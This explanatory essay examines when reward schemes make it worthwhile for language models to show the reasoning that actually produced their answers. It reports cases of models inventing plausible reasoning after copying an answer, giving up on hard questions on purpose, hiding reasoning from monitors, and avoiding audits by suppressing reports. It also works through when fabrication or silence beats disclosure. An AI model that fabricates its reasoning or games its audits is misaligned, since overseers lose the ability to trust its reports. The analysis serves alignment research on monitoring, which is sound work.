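# Reward schemes that make showing the reasoning a model's best strategy

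## What it means for showing the work to be the best strategy

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a person or program gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and small changes to the model's internal weights make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the strongest current models write out some reasoning before they answer. Developers check this reasoning for mistakes and misconduct, mostly with automated monitors.

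How far readers can rely on the reasoning a model shows depends partly on what its training rewarded. Some reward schemes give a model the most reward for showing the reasoning that led to its answer, while others give it as much or more for showing none or making some up.

### Policies and chains of thought

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a solution as one action, so its policy maps a problem and the steps so far to a next step. Let π(y | x) be the probability of response y to problem x, and r(x, y) its reward. The expected reward on that problem is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all responses, and training adjusts π to raise the average expected reward over problems. The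 optimal strategy under a scheme is the behavior with the highest expected reward, where "strategy" means only a pattern of output and doesn't imply a plan or intention.

The chain of thought is the text a model writes between receiving a problem and giving its final answer. This text may be part of the computation, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe it as working memory. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers and can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down as a token and reading it again. A long enough serial calculation therefore has to run through the text. The chain of thought may also be an explanation, written out of habit, for a problem the model could have solved without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call the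 first case a necessity to think out loud and the second a propensity to do so, and a single line can be some of each.

### Written, legible and faithful

Suppose a teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, puts 6 pencils aside and shares the rest equally among 7 pupils. Finding how many each pupil gets takes three steps: 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42, and 42 ÷ 7 = 6.

Reasoning is *legible* if a less capable reader can follow and check it, and *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the answer. Written reasoning can lack either property. Suppose a model works through the three steps in its own shorthand, such as "bq4 / −h / sv7 → 6". This reasoning is faithful, but nobody else can read it. Now suppose the answer key has leaked into the prompt, and the model copies the 6 and then writes out the three steps. Every line is true and easy to check, but none of it produced the answer. The faithful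 report would be "I copied 6 from the answer key", which is legible but contains no arithmetic.

Copying first and explaining afterwards is one way for reasoning to be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list two more: a model may need the extra tokens for internal computation that the words do not describe, or it may carry information in word choices and orderings that an ordinary reader would never notice. Measuring readability will not detect any of these problems, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which proposes such a measure, treats faithfulness separately.

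Text that reads easily can also be hard to check. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked models to find security flaws in code. One model explained that stray null characters would make a program set aside too little memory. The explanation was fluent but wrong, since all the functions involved stop at the same null character. A jury of three language models accepted it, even though they were given the reference answer, but a human expert rejected it.

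Disclosure means showing an overseer the intermediate reasoning that actually led to the answer. The reasoning therefore has to be written down and faithful, and it is not much use to the overseer unless it is also legible.

### Two ways to give reward, three ways to earn it

Outcome supervision rewards a model based only on the final result. Process supervision rewards it based on a judgment of the intermediate steps, made by a person or by a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. The two can reward the same solution to the pencil problem differently. The solution 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 6 = 42, 42 ÷ 7 = 6 contains two errors that cancel out. Outcome supervision gives it full reward, but all three steps fail under the labeling rule of Uesato and colleagues, which counts everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. A solution that correctly reaches 42 and then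 writes 42 ÷ 7 = 5 gets no outcome reward, though its first two steps pass.

Under either kind of scheme, the model can hide its work and print only "6", show its real work, or show invented steps that did not lead to the answer. Showing its real work is optimal only if the expected reward is at least as high as for both alternatives.

Under outcome supervision, each strategy's average reward is the model's chance of being right. If the model needs the written steps to do the sum, hiding them lowers its accuracy and therefore its reward. If it can do the sum silently, all three strategies earn the same. The second situation is becoming more common. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought.

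Process supervision can make hiding the reasoning score worse than showing it, but this depends on how the step scores are combined. Averaging them gives full marks to a bare "6", because it counts as a one-step solution with no mistakes. Adding them up rewards padding. Even if the designer fixes this by requiring all three steps, invented work is still a problem, because the judge sees only text and an invented derivation can be identical to a real one. In the leaked-key case, a judge would mark down the honest report, so invention strictly beats disclosure where an overseer would most want to know the truth. To make invention a worse strategy than disclosure, a scheme needs some evidence beyond how the steps look, or a penalty large enough to outweigh the chance of escaping detection.

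### Optimal, dominant or merely tied

Whether disclosure is optimal can depend on who is reading. A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other parties do, which is a stronger property. Take some made-up rewards, with one reader who probes the steps and catches many invented ones, and another who looks only at the answer:

| Strategy | Careful reader | Hasty reader |
|---|---|---|
| Show real work | 0.90 | 0.90 |
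| Hide work | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Show invented work | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Disclosure is weakly dominant because it is strictly best against the careful reader and ties for best against the hasty one. If the reward scheme subtracts 0.05 for the length of any written reasoning, disclosure scores 0.85 with either reader. It still wins easily against the careful reader, but hiding wins against the hasty one, so disclosure is no longer dominant.

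Some readers are hasty. Across the three models that Li and colleagues tested, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It is therefore risky to rely on a scheme whose good properties hold only when the judge is careful.

When disclosure is only tied for the best strategy, the reward does not push the model toward disclosure or keep it there. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy case with five possible outputs, which the starting model produces with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct. Any policy that produces only those three earns the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among them, so infinitely many policies are optimal. If the three represent a right answer with real steps, with no steps and with invented steps (this interpretation is not Dymetman's), then a policy that always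 invents steps earns the same reward as one that always discloses the real ones.

The reward alone doesn't determine which optimal policy training reaches, and the starting model is the obvious candidate for what does. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the starting model's. Dymetman shows that as this penalty becomes very small, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In the toy case, that gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so disclosure makes up a fifth of the correct answers both before and after training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove under idealized conditions that training settles on the optimal policy nearest the starting one even with no explicit penalty. In their experiments with language models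 and a small image classifier, reinforcement learning also stayed closer to the starting model than training on fixed example answers did.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find that training widens the lead of the more probable of two correct outputs with equal reward, most quickly while the model still makes many mistakes. In their analysis, the push on each output equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. In Dymetman's example, half of the starting attempts are right, so every correct output has an advantage of 0.5. The output with probability 0.22 therefore gets a push of 0.11, while the one with probability 0.10 gets 0.05. The disagreement with Shenfeld and colleagues seems to come from the idealization of training, since reweighting whole samples by reward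 preserves the proportions among correct outputs, while small gradient steps on their scores do not. Under both accounts, a tie in reward does not favor showing the reasoning as such.

Something close to this tie occurs in practice. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle tasks and rewarded only the final answer. They measured how much the answer changed when they cut the reasoning short, and whether a second model could get an unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone. During training, the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Tasks that scored higher on either measure at the start tended to score higher on it at the end, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62. On the tasks where both measures ended near zero, the researchers retrained the model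 to answer directly, and it did about as well, averaging 5 percentage points better.

They also changed the model's starting habits. On eight of the low-scoring tasks, they showed the model 64 worked solutions before the same reinforcement learning. The first measure ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the solutions. The worked solutions also raised accuracy, so this is not a clean test of a tie, but the reward was the same in both cases.

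Chance can also affect how training changes behavior that the reward doesn't cover. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers inside a box, then asked it to put the answer after four hash marks instead. The starting model had done this 95% of the time. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seed, compliance fell by between 35 and 74 percentage points in four runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth.

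A reward that carries no information is the extreme case of a tie. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable scoring, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause. One explanation is that training amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code, and another is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 trained on identical responses with identical random rewards still produced different results, so at least part of the effect depends on the starting checkpoint.

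Training can change the chain of thought even when the reward ignores it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when safe-looking outputs are rewarded. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs can generalize to producing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so the reward indirectly reinforces that reasoning.

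### What training actually finds

A model may not learn to disclose its reasoning even when the reward scheme makes disclosure strictly the best strategy, because training reinforces only what the model produces. If a model discloses once in a thousand attempts and the developer samples eight attempts per problem, more than 99% of problems will have no disclosure to reward.

Training can also reach a good policy and then lose it. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) followed five common training recipes on two model families. Accuracy, which the reward measured, rose and then dropped abruptly, so the final policy scored worse than earlier ones. They trace the drop to training that concentrates on a single way of solving problems until too few methods remain.

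The same limits can hide a bad scheme. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to find a flaw in the scoring cannot exploit it, and that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting such flaws while Qwen models of similar size did not. A scheme under which invented reasoning earns the most may therefore look sound when tested on a model that has not yet learned to invent it.

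## Penalties, audits and the cost of showing work

A developer who wants a model to show its work can take reward away when it hides the work or makes it up. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often someone catches the offense and on the tokens, time and checker's attention that written reasoning uses.

On the forum LessWrong, the user markacochran proposed a scheme of this kind called Witness or Wager. The model must back each claim with a witness, meaning something a checker can verify, such as a derivation, a citation or code with tests. If no witness is available, the model may instead give a wager, which is a probability with the evidence for it.

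### When a penalty makes showing the better choice

The first version of the proposal asked when showing work is strictly optimal, and offered this condition:

Pq > R − Cw

P is the penalty for lying or deliberate obscurity, q is the probability that checking catches it, R is the reward for an answer without its reasoning, and Cw is the cost of providing the witness.

It is easy to derive the condition afresh. Let S be the reward for an answer that comes with its work. Hiding the work pays R − qP on average, and showing it pays S − Cw. Showing is therefore better when

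qP > R − S + Cw

If the reward is the same with or without the work, R and S cancel and the condition becomes qP > Cw, so the expected penalty only has to exceed the cost of writing the work out.

The posted version reverses the effect of Cw, the cost of showing work. As Cw rises, R − Cw falls, so the condition becomes easier to meet when it should become harder. If R = S = P = 1 and Cw = 0.1, showing yields 0.9 and hiding yields 1 − q, where q is the detection rate. Any detection rate above 10% is therefore enough, but the posted version requires more than 90%. If Cw rises to 0.9, showing yields only 0.1 and the detection rate has to exceed 90%, but the posted version requires only 10%. A 20% detection rate would then satisfy the posted version, even though the model would get 0.8 for hiding its work and only 0.1 for showing it.

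A later version by the same author, *Witness-or-Wager*, gives the condition αP > Δ + Cw, where α is the probability of an audit (a check on some of the cases) and Δ is the gain from a correct answer. The cost, Cw, now has the right sign. Whether Δ belongs in the condition depends on which answers earn it. If only answers without a witness earn it, Δ is R − S and the two conditions agree. If answers with a witness earn it too, Δ should cancel. Leaving it in would require α to exceed 1.1 in the example, which is impossible for a probability, when auditing 11% of answers is enough.

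The later version also lets the model stay silent for a reward of zero. In the example, a model with less than a 10% chance of being right would do better to stay silent, because its expected reward for answering would be less than the cost of the witness.

### Invented work is harder to deter

Missing steps are obvious without an audit, so q is close to 1 for plain hiding, and a penalty slightly larger than Cw is enough. Invented work is the difficult case because it looks like real work.

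Suppose that inventing the steps costs Ci, and that a check exposes invented steps with probability d. Invention then has an expected net reward of S − Ci − dP, so real work beats it when dP > Cw − Ci. If invention costs 0.05 in the example, a detection rate above 5% is enough. This low threshold assumes that the judge rewards real and invented work equally before penalties, and that it never penalizes real work by mistake.

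The leaked answer key from the previous section breaks the assumption that honest and invented reasoning earn the same reward. The honest line "I copied 6 from the answer key" might earn 0.3, while an invented derivation earns 1. Ignoring writing costs, dP now has to exceed 0.7 for honesty to be the better strategy. In Li and colleagues' test, the jury caught 4 of 34 wrong analyses. If the judge caught invented steps only that often, the penalty would have to be about six times the reward for a right answer.

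Mistaken penalties are a worse problem. If the judge also penalizes real work with probability f, real work is the better strategy only when (d − f)P > Cw − Ci. A larger penalty then helps only if the judge penalizes invented steps more often than real ones. If the judge can't tell them apart, d equals f, and no penalty will make real work the better strategy when inventing steps takes less effort.

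### Frequent checks or heavy penalties

In these inequalities, only the product of the detection rate and the penalty matters. A penalty of 50 on 2% of cases should therefore work as well as a penalty of 5 on 20%. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about crime in 1968, treating offenders as people who weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how to audit people who can exaggerate a claim, such as applicants for welfare benefits. On average, a false claim earns its payment minus the audit probability p times the penalty, and an honest claimant never pays a penalty. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Lying then earns 2 − 4p on average, so honesty is strictly better once p exceeds 25%. At exactly 25% the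 two tie, and Das and colleagues assume that ties go against the auditor, so the claimant lies. Every rate above 25% therefore works, but there is no best rate, because a slightly lower one that still works is always cheaper. They also prove that raising the penalty never hurts the auditor.

In actual training, the mix of audit probability and fine matters as well as their product. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from a small, flawed reward model, and audited some of its responses with two better reward models. An audited response received the better models' score, minus a fine if the flawed model had rated it much too highly. The researchers varied the audit probability and the fine while keeping their product at 1. Two judge models compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model.

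| Audit probability | Fine multiplier | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Each tenfold increase in audit frequency added 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the noise that rare, heavy fines add to training. Their algorithm draws eight responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. Only about 15% of these groups contain an audited response at a 2% audit rate, compared with 83% at a 20% rate. When a heavy fine does occur, it dominates the update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with the rare fines and −7.5 with the frequent ones. These audits checked the quality of the answers, not the reasoning behind them, but the same difficulty should affect any rare penalty that a model has to learn about by trial and error.

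Raising the penalty can fail for another reason if the auditor is also a model in training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a solver and an auditor that learn together. Let Ω be what the solver gains by misbehaving, and let rA and rM be its rewards when an audit finds good and bad behavior. Behaving well is the solver's better strategy when the audit rate times (rA − rM) exceeds Ω, which is Becker's condition again. The auditor earns a reward for each offense it catches but loses reward for every audit and every false alarm. Once the solver rarely misbehaves, the auditor can expect to lose more reward by auditing than it gains.

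Neither side can gain by changing its behavior only when the audit rate is Ω/(rA − rM) and the solver behaves well at a rate of

(catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

The solver's own penalty does not appear in this expression. Suppose Ω is 0.2, rA − rM is 1, and the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses another 0.5 for a false alarm. The auditor then checks 20% of the time and the solver behaves well 60% of the time. If the developer doubles rA − rM, the audit rate falls to 10% and good behavior stays at 60%.

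Because this balance is also unstable, Agarwal and colleagues used a controller that kept switching between eight sets of rewards during training. They tested it on programming problems, where the solver could submit code or abstain and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. The share of attempts in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while under two fixed sets of rewards it ended at about 60%. They ran each method only once. On a separate benchmark, the solver submitted wrong code less often than under a simple fixed reward (57% against 84%), but it abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall. When they trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a small reward for abstaining, it abstained almost every time.

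### A trader and a risk manager

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies a similar condition to reasoning that one model sends to another. A trader proposes a financial position and can attach a short free-text explanation and up to four checkable claims, covering its intent, two risk limits and its confidence. With probability q, a risk manager audits the proposal by comparing some or all of the claims with the facts. It approves proposals that pass and rejects those that fail. In unclear cases, it also rejects any proposal that lacks checkable claims. The designers impose that rule, though economic theory gives reasons why withholding information may count against whoever withholds it.

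A trader with a bad proposal gains V if the risk manager approves it and loses L if an audit exposes it. Let p be the overall probability of exposure, Cm the cost of writing a misleading set of claims and Ch the cost of writing an honest one. Misreporting pays (1 − p)V − pL − Cm, and honest reporting pays −Ch. Honesty is therefore at least as good when

p(V + L) ≥ V + Ch − Cm

Bańka and Chudziak swap the two costs, printing V + Cm − Ch. The first version of Witness or Wager made the same slip, which makes honesty look easier to sustain when honesty costs more. It probably makes little difference to Bańka and Chudziak's experiment, where the explanations averaged 17 to 18 words and the two costs were probably close. If the costs are equal, the condition is p ≥ V/(V + L).

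In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both roles, with 200 episodes per setting for each of five random seeds. About half the proposals were borderline, meaning within the limits but close to them. When the trader could attach claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline proposals at almost every audit rate. When the trader could send only the proposal, the risk manager approved about 9% with no audits, and approvals fell to zero when it audited everything. At q = 0.3, the two agents' combined payoff per borderline episode was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without them.

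Much of this gap follows from the rule that rejects unclear proposals that contain no claims. The experiment also had no condition in which the trader sent only free text, so it can't separate the benefit of checkable claims from the benefit of extra information.

The researchers then changed the payoffs while holding the audit rate at 30%:

| V | L | Exposure needed for honesty to pay | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
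|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

With a 30% audit rate, the probability of exposure is at most 30%. Misreporting should therefore have been the better strategy when L was 1 or 2, yet bad approvals stayed below 1% in both cases, as they did in the original setup with no audits. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 seldom misreported in a way that won approval, whatever the rewards and penalties. The researchers did not train the model on these rewards, so the experiment does not test the inequality.

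Bańka and Chudziak also varied how many claims each audit checked. When audits checked one claim, none failed, and 0.6% of approved proposals broke the limits, compared with 1.0% when audits checked all four. They interpret this as deterrence by the threat of a spot check, but a trader with little tendency to misreport would produce the same result.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Witness or Wager uses a stated probability when no proof is available. This works only if an honest probability earns a higher reward than an exaggerated one. A proper scoring rule ensures this on average, because it gives the highest expected reward when the speaker states their true belief.

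Not every sensible-looking payment is proper. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and its reward is its stated confidence if it is right and 1 minus that confidence if it is wrong. Stating 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but claiming certainty earns 0.70. The Brier score avoids this by using squares. If c is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is −(c − a)². When the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

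−(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the statement, and it is highest when c = p. In the example, an honest statement now scores −0.21 and a claim of certainty scores −0.30.

A model rewarded only by the Brier score can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by adding 1 for a correct answer. If a model states its true probability p of being right, its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model's best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state that probability accurately.

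On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward had a typical gap of 0.03 between stated confidence and actual accuracy, compared with 0.37 for one trained on correctness alone. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On math problems, this reward reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10. The model trained with it on HotpotQA also had a smaller gap on six other datasets (0.21 against 0.46), so the improvement carried over to some extent.

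The loophole reopens if the confidence part of the reward is too large. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, doubled this part, the Brier penalty, while keeping the reward for a correct answer at 1. A model that tries its best and honestly reports its chance p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions.

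A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to do this in some cases, though the bad incentive was the same in all of them. On the hardest questions in a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy was 9.6% when the Brier part of the reward was doubled, 20.3% with the standard Brier part, and 21.0% when it was trained on correctness alone. Near the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled Brier part also cut its accuracy almost to zero on a set of difficult math problems, but barely changed it on an easier set.

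Tan and colleagues prove a general test for schemes that score confidence with a proper scoring rule. A model never gains by giving up if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are stated with almost no confidence. The reward of Damani and colleagues just passes, because both answers earn 0. Doubling its Brier term changes these rewards to −1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the scheme fails.

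Tan and colleagues also derive such schemes from a simple quiz in work by Kalai and colleagues. The quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Suppose the model takes the quiz at every threshold and answers at all those below its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the resulting scores gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold, the sum equals the reward of Damani and colleagues.

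Witness or Wager does not use a proper scoring rule. In the later version, a checker judges a wager by whether the evidence and reasoning justify the probability, without waiting to see whether the claim is true. This is useful for claims that nobody can settle soon, but plausible invented evidence can earn as much as real evidence. A proper scoring rule avoids relying on plausibility because it compares the probability with what turns out to be true. However, it rewards only the probability, so a model can make up every step of its reasoning and still be rewarded for an accurate probability.

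The proposal also ranks a witness above any wager, so that models don't hedge when they could prove something. Without this ranking, a wager can score slightly higher than a proof. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, a model that is 95% sure earns 0.9025 on average, while a proof that earns 1, minus 0.1 for the effort of writing it, nets 0.9. The ranking is hard to enforce, because the checker has to determine whether the model could have written a proof.

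### When checking what the model reports rewards silence

Scoring rules can also apply to an explanation if its truth can be measured. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply them to a narrow kind of explanation. They divide the input into factors, such as the numbers in a math problem or the paragraphs of a passage. The model answers the question and then rates how much each factor influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. Like a confession, this rating is separate from the answer. A factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The researchers estimate Δ by replacing the factor several times and counting how often the answer changes.

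This test provides evidence of faithfulness that does not depend on how convincing the explanation looks. In the leaked-key case, a checker could change the 6 in the key to a 9. If the model's answer changed too, a report that gave the key no importance would be false. But the checker would have to think of listing the key as a factor, and the test would not show whether the model actually used the steps it wrote.

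In one example of such a check, a question described an interview in which Helen did badly on the math questions and John did well, and asked who was good at math. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John. Its answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' identities, their qualifications or the framing of the question, but it had rated identity and qualifications at 0 and given high ratings to two factors that made no difference.

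#### Why honest reports lose to silence

The Counterfactual Brier Score that Zhang and colleagues use is the ordinary Brier score applied to each factor. If r is the reported importance and D is the fraction of n replacements that changed the answer, the model loses (r − D)². The average loss on a checked factor is

(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term is noise from testing only a few replacements, and it penalizes even a perfectly honest report. For a factor with an influence of 0.5, tested with three replacements, it is 1/12. In the model of Das and colleagues, by contrast, an honest person loses nothing in an audit and has no reason to avoid one.

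If the chance of checking each factor is fixed in advance, the noise adds the same penalty whatever the model reports, so the truthful report is the single best one as long as every factor has some chance of being checked. However, each check requires running the model again, and a checker with a limited budget would tend to use it on the factors that the model calls important. Zhang and colleagues show that when the chance of a check is proportional to reported importance, a model has a reason to rate everything at 0, because it then avoids all checks and any penalty. An honest report is penalized whenever a factor with partial influence is checked.

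This argument depends on the noise. If a factor's influence is exactly 0 or 1, every replacement gives the same result and an honest report has no loss, so silence scores only as well as honesty. In the hiring example that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, all the influences are 0 or 1, so the model would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

A simulation estimated how large the effect could be by computing an agent's best report on 4,000 sets of influences measured from real models. With checks proportional to reported importance, the agent suppressed 36.9% of factors, rating them at 0 although they had some influence. It reported the other 63.1% truthfully, probably because they had no influence and 0 was the true rating. The agent therefore seems to have rated every factor at 0.

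Adding a bonus for each reported factor that gets checked reduces suppression but encourages the model to overstate how much factors influenced it. Suppose the bonus is 0.25 and a factor has no influence. If the model rates it at 0.3, it loses 0.09 in a check but gains the 0.25 bonus. Any rating between 0 and 0.5, the square root of the bonus, gives a net gain. With a bonus, the simulated agent suppressed only 0.4% of factors but inflated 63.1% of them. That matches the share it had previously rated truthfully, so the inflated factors probably had no influence.

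#### How large the audit floor has to be

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing some or all of the checks without looking at the report. When all the checks were chosen this way, the simulated agent reported 100% of factors truthfully. They also tried an audit floor, which spreads a fixed share of the budget evenly over all factors and assigns the rest by reported importance. With a floor of 10%, about 98% of reports were truthful. The results were similar with two other proper scoring rules, so the problem comes from how the checks are chosen, not from the Brier score.

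The paper's Theorem 5 gives the floor above which telling the truth is a better strategy than total silence. It does not compare the truth with reports that distort some factors. The required floor depends on the influences and can be well above 10%.

Suppose there are two factors, each with an influence of 0.5, with three replacements per check and a budget of one check. An honest report always gets one check and loses 1/12 on average. A silent report gets a check only from the floor, and when it does, it loses 0.5² for being wrong plus 1/12 for noise, or 1/3 in total. If the floor is a share α of the budget, silence loses α/3 on average.

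| Floor | Average loss from silence | Average loss from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 25% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The floor therefore has to exceed 25%. At 10%, a model clearly does better by staying silent. More replacements would help, because they reduce the noise that lowers the reward for honest reports. With n replacements per check, the floor has to exceed 1/(n + 1), so a 10% floor is enough only with at least ten replacements.

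A model can do better by staying silent about one factor than by telling the truth, even when total silence would do worse. Zhang and colleagues tested partly distorted reports only by simulation and found that the truth was best at floors of 10% or more, but this does not hold in general. Suppose the budget and number of replacements stay the same, but one factor is decisive, with an influence of 1, while the other still has an influence of 0.5. Total silence now does worse than the truth at any floor above about 4%. But a model can rate the decisive factor at 1 and the uncertain one at 0. With a 10% floor, this sends 95% of checks to the decisive factor, where the report is accurate and there is no noise. The average loss is 0.017, compared with 0.029 for the truth. The truth beats this report only when the floor exceeds about 18%. Even then, rating the uncertain factor slightly below 0.5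 gains a little, unless all the checks are independent of the report.

#### Whether models respond to these incentives

Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial models, without training them. They described an audit rule to each model and had it choose from a menu of reports that included the truth and total silence. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, the models nearly always chose silence under proportional checks and the truth under independent ones. Without those figures, they mostly did not work out the incentive themselves. They chose the truth much less often and adapted only weakly to the audit rule. In longer games with feedback after each round, proportional checks led to somewhat more suppression.

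Reinforcement learning can teach a model to avoid audits even if the model never reasons about them, because it reinforces whatever happens to escape them. The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers a little evidence on this. In one condition, they audited every response that the flawed reward model scored higher than a second reward model did by more than a set threshold. A policy could avoid these audits by keeping the gap just below the threshold. Over the last 500 of the 600 training steps, the policy produced 3.7% more responses with gaps in that range than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. Any avoidance was also too limited to reduce the number of audits, which rose from the intended 5% of responses to 8.2%.

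## Economic theory on when informed parties disclose

The inequalities in the previous section assume that the developer sets the reward for an answer without its reasoning. In a market, the equivalent reward for a seller who discloses nothing depends on what buyers guess about the product's quality. A sensible guess takes into account which sellers would stay silent. Under some conditions, such guesses lead almost every seller to disclose, even without fines or audits.

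### How silence unravels

Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 would then do better by showing proof. Only qualities 1 and 2 would remain unproven, so buyers would pay silent sellers 1.5, and sellers of quality 2 would show proof too. Sellers of quality 1 would have no reason to, since they get 1 either way. Economists call this process unraveling.

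Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, since buyers assume the worst quality that fits the statement. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, where Grossman expected the temptation to mislead to be strongest.

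Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

To apply this to a model in training, we can define quality as the reward a grader would give if it saw the reasoning that actually led to the answer. A copied answer might have quality 1 and a sound derivation quality 4. The first difficulty is that a grader does not automatically infer low quality from missing reasoning. If its instructions assign a reward of 2.5 to every answer without reasoning, responses of quality 1 and 2 earn more when their reasoning is left out, and nothing causes that reward to fall.

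The developer has to build in the skepticism. One way is to fix the reward for silence at 1. Another is to audit some silent responses periodically and reset the reward to their average quality. In the example, resetting the reward from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1 completes the unraveling, provided that training adjusts the model's behavior after each reset.

Milgrom also describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither gains by changing behavior alone. He sets it aside as unnatural because a self-interested buyer would not ignore precise information. This argument does not apply to a grader, which follows whatever rule the developer gives it, and under outcome supervision that rule is to ignore the reasoning.

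#### What a checker can verify

Both proofs assume the informed party can't lie. Grossman is concerned with facts a third party can easily check, such as a diamond's weight, rather than promises that a product will make the buyer happy. Reasoning contains both kinds of claim. A checker can confirm that 4 × 12 = 48, but usually can't confirm that a given step produced the answer. In the leaked-key case, a model that copied the answer can present three valid steps instead of staying silent, and the grader sees what looks like full disclosure. The unraveling argument therefore supports legible reasoning more than faithful reasoning.

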